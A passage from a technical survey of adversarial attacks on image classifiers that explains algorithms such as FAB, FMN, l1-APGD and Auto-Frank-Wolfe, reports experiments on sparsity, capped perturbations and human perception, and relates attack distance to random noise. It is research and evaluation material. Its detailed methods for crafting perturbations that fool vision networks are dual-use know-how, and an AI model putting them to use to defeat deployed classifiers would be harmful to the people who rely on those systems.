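For a deep network, the attack must also estimate the plane. Modas and colleagues rely on earlier findings that decision boundaries curve little near natural images. They run l2 DeepFool to find a nearby boundary point x_B and use the gradient difference there as the plane's normal. The inner solver then moves the image to the plane. If the class hasn't changed, the attack repeats both stages from the new image. It often needs several rounds because a large change to a few pixels can move the image out of the region where the boundary is nearly flat.

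The target plane passes through the point x + λ(x_B − x), where λ ≥ 1, so a larger λ moves it further across the boundary. With λ near 1, the attack changes fewer pixels but fools the network less often and takes more rounds. Modas and colleagues compared their attack with JSMA, an older sparse attack. On MNIST, with λ = 1, their perturbations changed 2.9 times fewer pixels and took 4.7 times less time to compute. On CIFAR-10, with λ = 3, they changed 2.4 times fewer pixels and took 15.5 times less time.

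Those comparisons count changed pixels instead of measuring l1 distance. SparseFool has two weaknesses as a way to estimate l1 distance. It uses an l2 attack to choose the rival class, although the nearest class can depend on the norm. It also starts each round from the current image and never searches for a smaller perturbation of the original.

### FAB: projecting onto the plane and the box together

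The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) addresses the second weakness and covers p = 1, 2 and ∞. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) builds it on the problem solved by hand in the linear example: find the point z closest to a given image in lp such that z lies on a given plane and every entry of z is within its limits. This problem is convex for every p ≥ 1. For the three norms FAB covers, known algorithms solve it in time proportional to d log d, the same as sorting d numbers. If no valid image lies on the plane, FAB gets as close to the plane as the limits allow by moving every entry with a nonzero weight to the limit that brings z closer.

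Let x_0 be the original image and x_i the current one. Each iteration has these steps:

1. Linearise the score differences at x_i and choose the nearest rival class with DeepFool's distance formula.
2. Project both x_i and x_0 onto that plane within the box. Call the two movements δ and δ_0.
3. Set α = ‖δ‖_p / (‖δ‖_p + ‖δ_0‖_p), but no larger than a fixed maximum.
4. Take a weighted average of the two projections, with weight α on the one from x_0, after stretching both movements slightly to help cross the boundary. Clip the result.
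5. If the class has changed, record the perturbation if it is the shortest so far. Then move 10% of the way back towards x_0 and continue.

FAB's advantage over DeepFool comes from the projection from x_0, which draws every step back towards the original image. The weight α is small when x_i is already near the boundary. The linear approximation is computed at x_i, so it is more reliable there than at x_0. The backward step lets the attack approach the boundary repeatedly and search for shorter perturbations.

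After the last iteration, FAB refines its best result by searching the line between that point and x_0. It estimates where the two scores are equal by linear interpolation, evaluates the network there, and repeats this three times. It can also restart from random points around x_0, at a distance of half the length of the best perturbation so far.

Croce and Hein tested these additions on an MNIST network with adversarial training in l∞. Drawing the steps towards x_0 gave lower robust accuracy than DeepFool, even without the backward step. Adding the backward step and 100 restarts lowered it further. These tests didn't isolate the exact projection, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from handling the box correctly. FAB ignores the box when it chooses the rival class, because the formula in the first step assumes that pixel values are unlimited. The class that looks nearest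 may therefore depend on changing a pixel value that is already at its limit.

In every norm, FAB also gives the same result if all of a network's scores are multiplied by a positive constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions. Many other attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, a standard training objective. When the scores are large, this gradient can round to zero, so the attack stops moving and the network looks robust even if it isn't.

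### FMN and PDPGD: changing the projection to change the norm

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) presents the Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack. FMN alternately updates a radius ε and a perturbation δ instead of projecting onto a plane.

The radius update depends on what the attack has found so far. Before the first success, FMN sets

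ε = ‖δ‖_p + L / ‖∇L‖_q,

where L is the logit margin of the true class over its highest-scoring rival. This is the current length plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance. After each success, FMN reduces ε by a small percentage, or to the length of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller. If the image has since returned to its original class, it increases ε by a small percentage. The percentages shrink over the run, so the radius oscillates around the boundary less and less.

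FMN updates the perturbation δ by taking a step that lowers L, projecting δ onto the lp ball of radius ε, and clipping the image to the valid range. The step follows the gradient divided by its l2 length for every p, so changing p only requires replacing the norm that measures δ, the dual norm in the radius estimate, and the projection. DDN, the attack that FMN extends, works only in l2 and always rescales δ to length exactly ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that this rescaling hinders the search in sparse norms.

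FMN's radius estimate doesn't account for the allowed pixel range. In the linear example, the estimate starts at 0.5 in l1, although the true distance is 1.1. FMN corrects the estimate as it moves, but once the first entry reaches its limit, the formula still divides the remaining margin by 4, while the two entries that can still change have weights of only 2 and 1. *HO-FMN* (2024) extends the attack for p = 1, 2 and ∞ by also tuning its settings. It starts with ε = ∞ so that the radius doesn't restrict the initial search.

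*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) replaces the explicit radius with a penalty. Its attack minimises the perturbation's norm plus a weighted loss for images that the network still classifies correctly. It raises the loss's weight while the attack fails and lowers it after a success. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the loss alone, applies a proximal operator for the norm, and clips the pixels to their valid range. The proximal operator maps a vector v to the u that minimises t‖u‖_p + ½‖u − v‖_2², so it shortens v without moving far from it. It also works where the norm has no gradient, as in l1 when an entry is zero.

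| Norm | FMN: projection onto the ball of radius ε | PDPGD: proximal step of strength t |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | Limit every entry to between −ε and ε | Lower the largest magnitudes to a common level, removing t in total |
| l2 | Scale the vector down to length ε | Shorten the vector by t |
| l1 | Subtract the same amount from every magnitude, stopping at zero, until they sum to ε | Subtract t from every magnitude, stopping at zero |
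| l0 | Keep the ε largest entries | Set entries with magnitudes below √(2t) to zero |

The two operations in each row are closely related. FMN sets a maximum length for the perturbation, while PDPGD sets the amount by which to shorten it. Both papers report results that match or beat earlier attacks in most of their tests. Both attacks clip only after the norm operation, which is a weakness in l1.

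Neither FMN nor PDPGD extends easily to values of p other than 1, 2 and ∞, because each would need a projection that has no simple formula for those values. FMN would need to project onto the lp ball. PDPGD would need to project onto a ball of the dual norm, because its proximal step subtracts from a vector the projection of that vector onto a dual ball of radius t. An iterative solver could compute these projections, but it would add computation to every step of the attack.

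### Fixed budgets and the l1 ball inside the box

Many evaluations fix ε and look for the perturbation within that budget that does the most damage. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method. It repeatedly takes a step that increases a loss and projects the result back into the allowed set. If w is now the gradient of the loss, the steepest-ascent step is DeepFool's step rescaled to lp length ε:

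δ_i = ε · sign(w_i) · |w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1).

At p = 1, the step again changes only the entry with the largest gradient. This is very slow on an image with 3,072 entries, so SLIDE, an earlier l1 attack, changes the 1% of entries with the largest gradients (about 31 entries) by equal amounts.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that the limits on pixel values partly justify this heuristic. Under these limits, the best l1 step moves the entry with the largest gradient as far as its range allows, then the next largest, until the budget is used up. If pixel values are uniformly random, each entry can move by one half on average, so a budget of 12 covers about 24 entries (the exact expected number is 24.7). The number varies with the image and the gradient, so a fixed number of entries is rarely optimal.

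They also correct the projection. Earlier l1 versions of PGD projected onto the l1 ball and then clipped. The result is always a valid image within the budget, but it isn't the closest one to the point being projected. If u is that point, x the original image and γ_i the room of entry i towards u_i, the exact projection moves each entry away from x by

max(0, min(|u_i − x_i| − λ, γ_i)).

If these movements total at most ε with λ = 0, no change is needed. Otherwise, λ is the number that makes them sum to ε. The sum changes linearly between the values of λ at which an entry reaches zero or its limit, so an algorithm can find λ by sorting those values. This takes time proportional to d log d, about the same as for the l1 ball alone.

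In the linear example with an l1 budget of 0.5, a gradient step of l2 length 1 from x gives (−0.873, −0.436, −0.218). Projecting this step onto the l1 ball gives (−0.468, −0.032, 0), and clipping then reduces it to (−0.1, −0.032, 0). The result has l1 length 0.132, so about three quarters of the budget goes unused, and the margin falls from 2 to 1.54. The exact projection gives (−0.1, −0.309, −0.091), which uses the full budget and lowers the margin to 0.89.

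Croce and Hein prove that projecting and then clipping, the older method, gives a point at least as close to x in l1 distance as the exact projection does, and strictly closer under mild conditions. In simulations with random images and gradients, the older method ended far inside the ball when a step changed fewer than about 50 entries, and SLIDE changes 31. Attacks that used this method therefore had difficulty reaching parts of the allowed set.

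The l1-APGD attack combines the exact projection with steps that change fewer entries over time. It first changes 20% of the entries, then periodically resets this number to two thirds of the number of entries changed in its best perturbation so far. It also adapts the step size. A stronger version runs the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε and the rest at ε, because the larger balls make good starting points easier to find.

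Croce and Hein compared attacks on twelve CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 iterations and an l1 budget of 12. On eleven of them, l1-APGD found lower robust accuracy than SLIDE, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. The exception was a network whose defence makes gradients uninformative, and on it an attack that used no gradients did better than both.

This comparison changes several parts of the attack at once. A more direct test used each projection in turn with SLIDE, another older l1 attack and both forms of l1-APGD, on two networks. The exact projection improved nearly every run, but only slightly for the older attacks. Handling the box correctly therefore explains part of the advantage, and the adaptive steps probably explain much of the rest.

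A weak l1 attack also causes problems in adversarial training. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network against ten-step SLIDE. It stayed accurate under that attack, but its accuracy under l1-APGD fell to nearly zero during training. A network trained with ten steps of l1-APGD kept about 60% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Croce and Hein suspect that training with SLIDE failed because its perturbations vary too little in how many entries they change, but they don't claim to have explained the failure.

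The box constraint matters less at the customary l2 and l∞ budgets than at the l1 budget. With an l∞ budget of 8/255, a perturbation can push an entry out of range only if that entry starts within 8/255 of 0 or 1. With an l1 budget of 12, it can move several entries across the whole range.

### Frank-Wolfe steps for any p above 1

Other values of p have no simple projection, so Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) developed Auto-Frank-Wolfe, which doesn't need one, in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*. They wanted to show users which changes to an image would make a classifier choose another class, and they preferred to search for those changes inside an l1.5 ball.

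At the current image x_k, the Frank-Wolfe method replaces the objective with its linear approximation and finds the point s_k that maximises it over the whole allowed set. It then moves part of the way there:

x_(k+1) = (1 − a_k) x_k + a_k s_k, with a_k between 0 and 1.

The lp ball and the box are both convex, so any point on the line between two allowed images is also allowed. Each step of the attack moves from one allowed image toward another, so it stays in the set without projection. The step size at iteration k is a_k = M / (2 + √k), where M starts at 2 and falls by a quarter whenever progress is too slow.

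The remaining task is to find s_k = x_0 + δ. With w as the gradient at x_k, the attack has to maximise w·δ subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and the box around x_0. Every useful movement has the sign of w_i, so only its size η_i is unknown. The problem becomes

maximise Σ |w_i| η_i, subject to Σ η_i^p ≤ ε^p and 0 ≤ η_i ≤ γ_i.

Introduce a multiplier μ > 0 as the price of the norm budget. Increasing η_i raises the objective at rate |w_i| and uses budget at a cost of pμ η_i^(p−1). For an entry below its limit, the two rates must be equal, which gives

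η_i = (|w_i| / (pμ))^(1/(p−1)).

If this exceeds γ_i, the gain is still larger than the cost when the entry reaches its limit, so η_i = γ_i. Together, the two cases give the formula that Boreiko and colleagues prove:

δ_i = sign(w_i) · min{ γ_i, (|w_i| / (pμ))^(1/(p−1)) }.

Raising μ shrinks every entry that is below its limit, so only one value of μ uses the budget exactly. Entry i reaches its limit when μ falls to |w_i| / (p γ_i^(p−1)). The algorithm sorts these thresholds, finds the interval that contains μ, and solves for μ directly, again in time proportional to d log d. If all entries with a nonzero gradient can reach their limits without exceeding the budget, the algorithm moves them there.

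The exponent 1/(p−1) equals 1 only at p = 2, so omitting it would make the formula wrong for every other p. Without the limits γ_i, the formula reduces to the steepest-ascent step given above.

For the linear example with p = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the unlimited step is (−0.458, −0.115, −0.029). Clipping it gives (−0.1, −0.115, −0.029), which lowers the margin by 0.66. The formula gives (−0.1, −0.434, −0.109), which has l1.5 length 0.5 and lowers the margin by 1.38.

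Boreiko and colleagues compared the exact step with the older practice of clipping after an unlimited step. On robust CIFAR-10 networks with an l2 budget of 2.5, the exact step improved results slightly but consistently. They expect clipping to weaken the attack more when p is close to 1, as the linear example suggests. In l2, where PGD-type attacks are available for comparison, an adaptive one raised the target class's probability only slightly more than Auto-Frank-Wolfe did. This suggests that avoiding projections weakens the attack only slightly, at least in l2.

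Auto-Frank-Wolfe works with a fixed budget, so to estimate a robust distance, an evaluator can run it at several radii and search for the smallest one at which it succeeds. The calculation above also suggests a minimum-norm attack for any p > 1. If we choose μ so that the perturbation reaches a plane instead of using up a budget, the same calculation solves FAB's projection problem. For p = 1.5 and 2, it gives the distances in the first table.

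### Numerical trouble near p = 1

The exponent 1/(p−1) is 2 at p = 1.5, 10 at p = 1.1 and 100 at p = 1.01. If one pixel's gradient is twice as large as another's and neither pixel is at its limit, the first moves 4 times as far at p = 1.5, 1,024 times as far at p = 1.1 and about 10^30 times as far at p = 1.01. Most neural network software uses single-precision numbers, which cover magnitudes from about 10^−45 to 10^38. At p = 1.01, a pixel whose gradient is one tenth of the largest has a relative movement of 10^−100, which is rounded to zero.

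This rounding is harmless without the box, because the rounded entries would barely move anyway. With the box, however, the entries with the largest gradients may reach their limits, leaving most of the budget to entries that the computer has already rounded to zero. Scaling the gradient by its largest entry doesn't solve this, so the software should instead scale by the largest entry that is still below its limit, or work with logarithms.

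As p approaches 1, the exact solution moves entries with |w_i| above μ to their limits and leaves those below μ unchanged, except that one entry may use the rest of the budget. This is the l1 step from *Mind the Box*, so an evaluator can use that formula at p = 1.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, followed this approach when they varied p from 1 to 2. They used l1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe from p = 1.01 upward, because values between 1 and 1.01 were numerically unstable. For a CIFAR-10 perturbation, the l1 length is at most 8% greater than the l1.01 length. If the results at those two values of p differed by more than that, the change of algorithm could be a cause.

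## What changes in the perturbation as p varies

The lp distance measures the size of a perturbation, but not how it is spread across the image's entries. In the linear example, the optimal perturbation without pixel limits changes one entry at p = 1 and all entries equally at p = ∞. In February 2026, Duhme and colleagues published measurements of this spread on real networks across a range of p values.

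The researchers varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and also tested p = 1.01. They tested five convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and four transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and a set of flower photographs. They attacked each network after ordinary training and again after adversarial training, in which three quarters of every batch were perturbed images with p drawn at random between 1 and 2.

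### Budgets matched by accuracy

Lengths in different norms aren't comparable, so for each p Duhme and colleagues find the budget ε_p at which the attack lowers a network's accuracy to one third of its accuracy on unperturbed images. A network with 90% accuracy on unperturbed images thus falls to 30% at every p.

This rule makes the shapes of the perturbations comparable because it holds the damage constant. An attack with a larger budget than it needs can make unnecessary changes. If the l2 budget were large and the l1 budget small, the two perturbations would differ partly because the l2 attack was stronger.

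The rule matches only average accuracy, so the images misclassified under attack at p = 1 may differ from those at p = 2. It also depends on the attack algorithm, because a weaker attack requires a larger budget to reach the same accuracy, and a larger budget can change the shape of the perturbation.

### Measures of sparsity and smoothness

A perturbation is sparse if a few entries account for most of the change. Counting nonzero entries is a poor test, because a perturbation with one large change and thousands of invisible ones would count as dense. Duhme and colleagues instead use two measures of concentration. For N entries with absolute values sorted from smallest to largest, c_1 ≤ … ≤ c_N, they are

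Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (c_k / ‖c‖_1) · (N − k + ½) / N,

Hoyer = (√N − ‖c‖_1 / ‖c‖_2) / (√N − 1).

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally a population shares its wealth. Both measures are 0 when all entries have the same size. When only one entry is nonzero, Hoyer is 1 and Gini is 1 − 1/N, which is almost 1 for an image. For the linear example without pixel limits, they give these values:

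| Norm minimised | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| l1.5 | 0.476 | 0.630 |
| l2 | 0.286 | 0.279 |
| l∞ | 0 | 0 |

Neither measure depends on where the changes are, so shuffling the pixels leaves both scores the same. Smoothness does depend on position. The idea is that blurring a smooth pattern hardly alters it, whereas blurring a checkerboard destroys it. If C_α(δ) is the perturbation after blurring with strength α, its smoothness is

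T(δ) = −∫ e^(−α) |C_α(δ) − δ| dα, over all α ≥ 0.

The minus sign gives smoother perturbations higher scores, and the exponential factor reduces the influence of heavy blurring. Duhme and colleagues use two versions, one with Gaussian blur and one with a filter that removes fine detail. A third measure is minus the l2 norm of the errors from predicting each pixel using the values and slopes at its neighbours.

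Unlike the sparsity measures, the smoothness measures depend on a perturbation's overall size. Doubling δ doubles the difference between δ and its blurred copy, so the larger perturbation scores as less smooth even though its shape is the same. An l1 attack probably produces a perturbation with a larger l2 norm than an l2 attack that does equal damage. The paper describes no rescaling to correct for this, so part of the rise in smoothness with p may be due to smaller perturbations.

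### Which p balances the two

On average, smoothness rises with p until about 1.4 and then levels off. Sparsity generally falls, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. To find the best compromise, Duhme and colleagues rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the tested values of p, separately for each network and dataset. They then choose the p with the highest minimum score across the measures.

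For convolutional networks, the best values of p cluster tightly around 1.3. For transformers, they are mostly between 1.4 and 1.5 and vary more. The exception is Swin-T v2, which averages 1.3 after ordinary training and 1.7 after adversarial training. Adversarial training generally raises the best p and makes it less consistent. Boreiko and colleagues had chosen p = 1.5 for their visual explanations by looking at the images, and that value is at the upper end of the range recommended on the basis of the sweep.

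Duhme and colleagues conclude that the usual choices, p = 1 and p = 2, are suboptimal when sparsity and smoothness both matter. Their scoring rule makes this conclusion almost inevitable. If smoothness is lowest at p = 1 and sparsity is lowest at p = 2, rescaling gives both endpoints a score of 0, so any value between them scores higher. For example, if sparsity fell linearly and smoothness rose linearly, the optimum would be p = 1.5 for every network. Extending the sweep to p = 3 would change the rescaling and could move the optimum. The difference between architectures is more informative because the same rule scored all the networks.

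### Whether sparsity peaks at p = 1

The more surprising claim is that sparsity isn't highest at p = 1, the norm researchers usually choose to get sparse perturbations. Both sparsity measures peak near p = 1.3. This peak is the highest value in the sweep for adversarially trained networks, but only a local maximum for ordinary ones. Their overall maximum is probably closer to p = 1, since sparsity mostly falls as p increases.

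The switch from l1-APGD at p = 1 to Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01 complicates the claim, and the paper by Duhme and colleagues is inconsistent about which attack's perturbations are sparser. One passage says those of l1-APGD are noticeably less sparse than those of Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01. A later passage first says the opposite, but then reports that l1-APGD changed more entries on most networks, with or without adversarial training. The l1-APGD perturbations were probably less sparse, since that count comes from a test designed to compare the two attacks and agrees with the first passage.

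Even this count may favour Auto-Frank-Wolfe, because rounding at p = 1.01 turns many of its tiny changes into exact zeros, and those entries count as unchanged.

A drop in sparsity between p = 1.01 and p = 1 probably comes from the algorithm, since the two norms are nearly identical. Duhme and colleagues also attribute the peak in sparsity at p = 1.3 mainly to the algorithms. But a change of algorithm can't explain why sparsity is higher at 1.3 than at 1.05 or 1.1, because Auto-Frank-Wolfe produced all three results. One possible cause is that each of its steps near p = 1 changes only a few entries, but the final perturbation is a weighted average of many steps. If different steps select different entries, the average changes all of them.

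There is little theoretical reason to expect sparsity to peak at p = 1.3. For a linear classifier, the sparsity of the optimal perturbation falls steadily as p rises, or stays constant where pixel limits make one perturbation optimal for a range of p. The sweep shows that these attacks didn't produce their sparsest perturbations at p = 1 on adversarially trained networks, but it doesn't establish that the same is true of the optimal perturbations.

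An l1 budget doesn't guarantee sparsity, since the usual budget of 12 is almost enough to change every entry of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) cites Jiang and colleagues, who attribute the slow and unstable progress of l1 adversarial training to such non-sparse perturbations.

### Capping each entry under an l1 budget

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) keeps p at 1 and tests whether l1 attacks depend on large changes to single entries. The perturbation must satisfy ‖δ‖_1 ≤ B and ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ c while pixels stay in range. The cap c applies separately to each colour channel of each pixel. At c = 1 the cap has no effect, and lowering it excludes more of the l1 ball. The attack enforces both limits at every step with an exact projection, which works like the one in l1-APGD except that no entry can change by more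 than c.

The experiments used three attacks (l1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN) on six undefended networks, which gives 18 settings. The budgets were 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. The cap chosen for each setting was the tightest that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misclassify. The table shows five of the 18 settings.

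| Network and dataset | Attack | Selected cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in median peak change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | l1-APGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 56% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | l1-APGD | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 97% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | l1-APGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% |
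| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | l1-APGD | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% |

In all 18 settings, a cap of 32/255 or less on the peak change kept at least 95% of the attack's success. The median attack kept 97% of its success while its peak change fell by 80%. The 97% partly reflects the selection rule, which rejects any cap that keeps less than 95%. The main finding is how tight the caps are, though this depends on the threshold. Requiring 99% instead of 95% raises the median cap from 8/255 to 32/255.

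The linear example shows how a cap on the change to each entry can have so little effect on an attack. Without pixel limits, the shortest l1 perturbation changes one entry by 0.5. With a cap of 0.3, the best perturbation is (−0.3, −0.3, −0.2), whose l1 length is 0.8. The cap therefore stops an attacker with a budget of 0.6 but not one with a budget of 1. The undefended networks have small robust distances, so most attacks had more budget than they needed. Consistent with this explanation, halving the budgets required a looser cap in 10 settings and a tighter one in none.

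A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it uses less of its budget. To check this, Shirian and colleagues measured the perturbation's l1 length for every image on which the capped attack succeeded, then ran the uncapped attack again with that length as its budget. With l1-APGD on CIFAR-10, the median peak change was 0.306 without the cap and 0.063 with it. On ImageNet, it was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. The uncapped attack still succeeded on 99% of these images for CIFAR-10 and 97% for ImageNet, so two very different perturbations of equal l1 length could fool the same network.

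They also report the effective support, ‖δ‖_1² / ‖δ‖_2², which is roughly the number of entries that share the change. In the matched control, it rose from 37 to 90 on CIFAR-10 and from 215 to 1,770 on ImageNet. Hoyer's measure, which depends only on the effective support and N, fell from 0.91 to 0.84 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.96 to 0.89 on ImageNet. The capped perturbations were still sparse by that measure, with an effective support of about 3% of the entries on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet.

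Clipping a finished perturbation to the cap works much worse than searching within the cap from the start. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, l1-APGD had a success rate of 46.7% with clipping afterwards and 92.2% with the search inside the cap. For FMN the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. The gap is probably larger for FMN because it looks for perturbations that barely cross the boundary, so removing almost any part of one restores the original class.

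The ViT-B/16 results also show that the baseline overestimates robustness. The success rate of l1-APGD rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also valid without the cap, so the uncapped attack missed adversarial perturbations that exist for at least 15% of the images. It would put robust accuracy at 36.5% of the correctly classified images, but the true value is at most 21.3%. On ResNet-50, repeating the attack five times reduced a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2, which suggests that limited search explains part of the gap.

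Results varied more among adversarially trained networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against l1 attacks, l1-APGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255. On one trained against l1, l2 and l∞ attacks together, it needed a cap of 64/255. On two networks trained against l∞ attacks, it did not keep 95% of its success under any of the tested caps. Training against l∞ attacks makes a network more resistant to small changes to many entries, so the attacker has to rely on large changes to a few.

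SLIDE is an apparent exception on the l∞-trained ImageNet network, where it kept all of its success at 4/255, probably because it had already missed the perturbations that a cap would exclude. Without a cap, it fooled only 6% of the images, compared with 21% for l1-APGD. Duhme and colleagues found the opposite pattern after adversarial training with p between 1 and 2, with attacks near p = 1 changing almost the whole image. The two results are compatible because that training included concentrated perturbations.

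### Whether any p matches human perception

Attackers care about sparsity and smoothness mainly because these properties are supposed to make changes harder to see. Many papers also assume that a change with a small lp norm is hard to see. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. About a fifth of those assumed without evidence that the norms match perception well, and half followed earlier papers.

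A norm does not measure how visible a perturbation is, because slight rotations and shifts can look harmless and still have a large norm. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give two CIFAR-10 examples that still look like the originals although their l2 distance is at least 15.8 and their l∞ distance at least 0.87.

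In a test of the first condition, 399 online participants chose one of ten labels for each image. Some saw unaltered images, some saw ordinary adversarial examples, and others saw images with perturbations of similar size designed to mislead both people and the network. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
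|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Perturbations of about the same length can therefore leave a digit readable or turn it into another digit. The CIFAR-10 results don't apply to current tests, though, because an l2 length of 6 is twelve times the customary limit of 0.5, and an l∞ length of 0.1 is more than three times the customary 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller perturbations may be unable to mislead people. They also measured whether people recognised the object, which is easier than noticing that something has changed.

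Sen and colleagues directly tested when people notice a perturbation, using a method that covers every p at once. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, macaw or cat at 299 by 299 pixels and increased a perturbation step by step until they could just see it. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. Eight of the ten perturbation patterns changed s entries by the same amount a, so their lp length was a · s^(1/p). If visibility depended only on lp length, two patterns with the same s would become visible at the same a, whatever the value of p.

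The prediction that perturbations with equal lp norms would be equally visible failed. On the cat image, the median participant noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a = 62 on the 0 to 255 scale, but noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. On the panda, a change to 288 scattered red values became visible at 57.5, but a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels became visible at 31. An lp norm does not depend on the position or colour of the changed values, so no choice of p can correct these errors.

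Some values of p still fit better than others. On the cat, changes to a block of 288 entries became visible at 35 per entry, and changes to a block of 30,603 entries became visible at 12. The two perturbations have equal lp norms when p ≈ 4.4. On the panda, however, changes to the whole image became visible at 9.5 per entry and changes to only a central block at 6, and no positive p can reproduce that order.

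Sen and colleagues found that lengths were most consistent across all the patterns at p = 3, though they still varied considerably. This value is outside the range Duhme and colleagues tested, and the l3 norm gives large individual changes more weight than l1 or l2 does. Three photographs and mostly artificial patterns are too little evidence to recommend l3 as a standard.

Other researchers have looked for a replacement for lp norms. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) found l0, l2 and l∞ unsuitable, so in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* they collected human ratings of adversarial images and used them to test fifteen image-quality metrics. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network computes from two images. With AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, LPIPS correlated at 0.94 with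 how visible several types of attack were to participants.

Sen and colleagues found that network features fitted worse than pixel norms. But they took the features from the same network that their adversarial perturbations targeted, and attacking a network is likely to change its features more than the image's appearance. This may explain much of the disagreement.

LPIPS also gives some indication of how visible the capped l1 perturbations are. On ResNet-50, the selected cap reduced the median LPIPS distance by 68% for l1-APGD and by 38% for FMN. Shirian and colleagues don't claim that people would find these changes harder to see. Their result agrees with Sen's in suggesting that large changes to single entries matter more than an l1 budget implies.

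Learned metrics, unlike lp norms, are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attack. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible perturbations can often reverse their similarity rankings. If an evaluator used such a metric to set the budget, the results would reflect weaknesses in both the metric and the classifier. An lp budget is easy to compute and check, so different laboratories can test exactly the same set of perturbations.

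Lp norms don't have to match perception to be useful for testing robustness. If a budget is small enough that no perturbation within it changes what the image shows, every change in the predicted class is an error by the classifier. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are probably that small, since they are 9 to 14% of the distance between the closest images of different classes. Failing such a test is clear evidence of a fault, but the test doesn't cover every harmless-looking change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a rotation people barely notice can produce a large lp distance.

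## From adversarial distance to random noise in any lp norm

An attack searches for the worst perturbation of a given length. Sensor noise, compression and rounding also change an image, but they don't target the classifier's weak points, and networks tolerate much larger perturbations of this kind. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, the robust distance determines how much larger these perturbations can be.

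### Why random noise must be about √d times as long

Suppose the boundary is a plane at l2 distance r_2(x) from the image. Only movement perpendicular to the plane brings the image closer to it, and the adversarial perturbation lies entirely in that direction. Random noise of length L spreads over d orthogonal directions, including this one. Its squared components sum to L², so they average L²/d, and a typical component is about L/√d. The noise therefore reaches the plane only when L is of the order of √d · r_2(x).

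The same calculation is simpler in terms of pixels. If every entry receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the noise has an l2 length of about σ√d, but its component towards the plane has standard deviation σ regardless of d. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.17 standard deviations with probability 1.5%, so the noise changes the class 1.5% of the time when σ = r_2(x) / 2.17. The noise is then about 0.46√d times as long as the adversarial perturbation, which has length r_2(x). For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is 388 and this ratio is about 179.

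Fawzi and colleagues separated the two kinds of robustness in 2015 and proved the √d relation for linear classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended it to curved boundaries and to a case between noise and attack, where m directions are chosen at random and the attacker finds the shortest combination of them that changes the classifier's output. The gradient's projection onto these directions is about √(m/d) times as long as the full gradient, so the distance grows by a factor of √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times as long as in an unrestricted attack. Mostly random noise can therefore be dangerous if an attacker controls a small part of it.

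The 2016 paper tested this on four networks, with 1,000 images for each and m between d/4 and d/100. On average, the measured distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted distance. Agreement was closest on the two ImageNet networks, and the deviation was largest on a small CIFAR-10 network at m = d/100.

The proof requires the boundary to curve so little that, at every point, a ball with a radius at least 5d/m times the adversarial distance can touch it from either side without crossing it. For a single random direction (m = 1) in a 224 by 224 image, the radius must be over 750,000 times the distance. From two-dimensional slices of one network's boundary, Fawzi and colleagues estimated a curvature low enough for m = d/1,000, which requires a radius of only 5,000 times the distance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the √d relation may hold where the proof doesn't apply.

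### Noise from an lp ball

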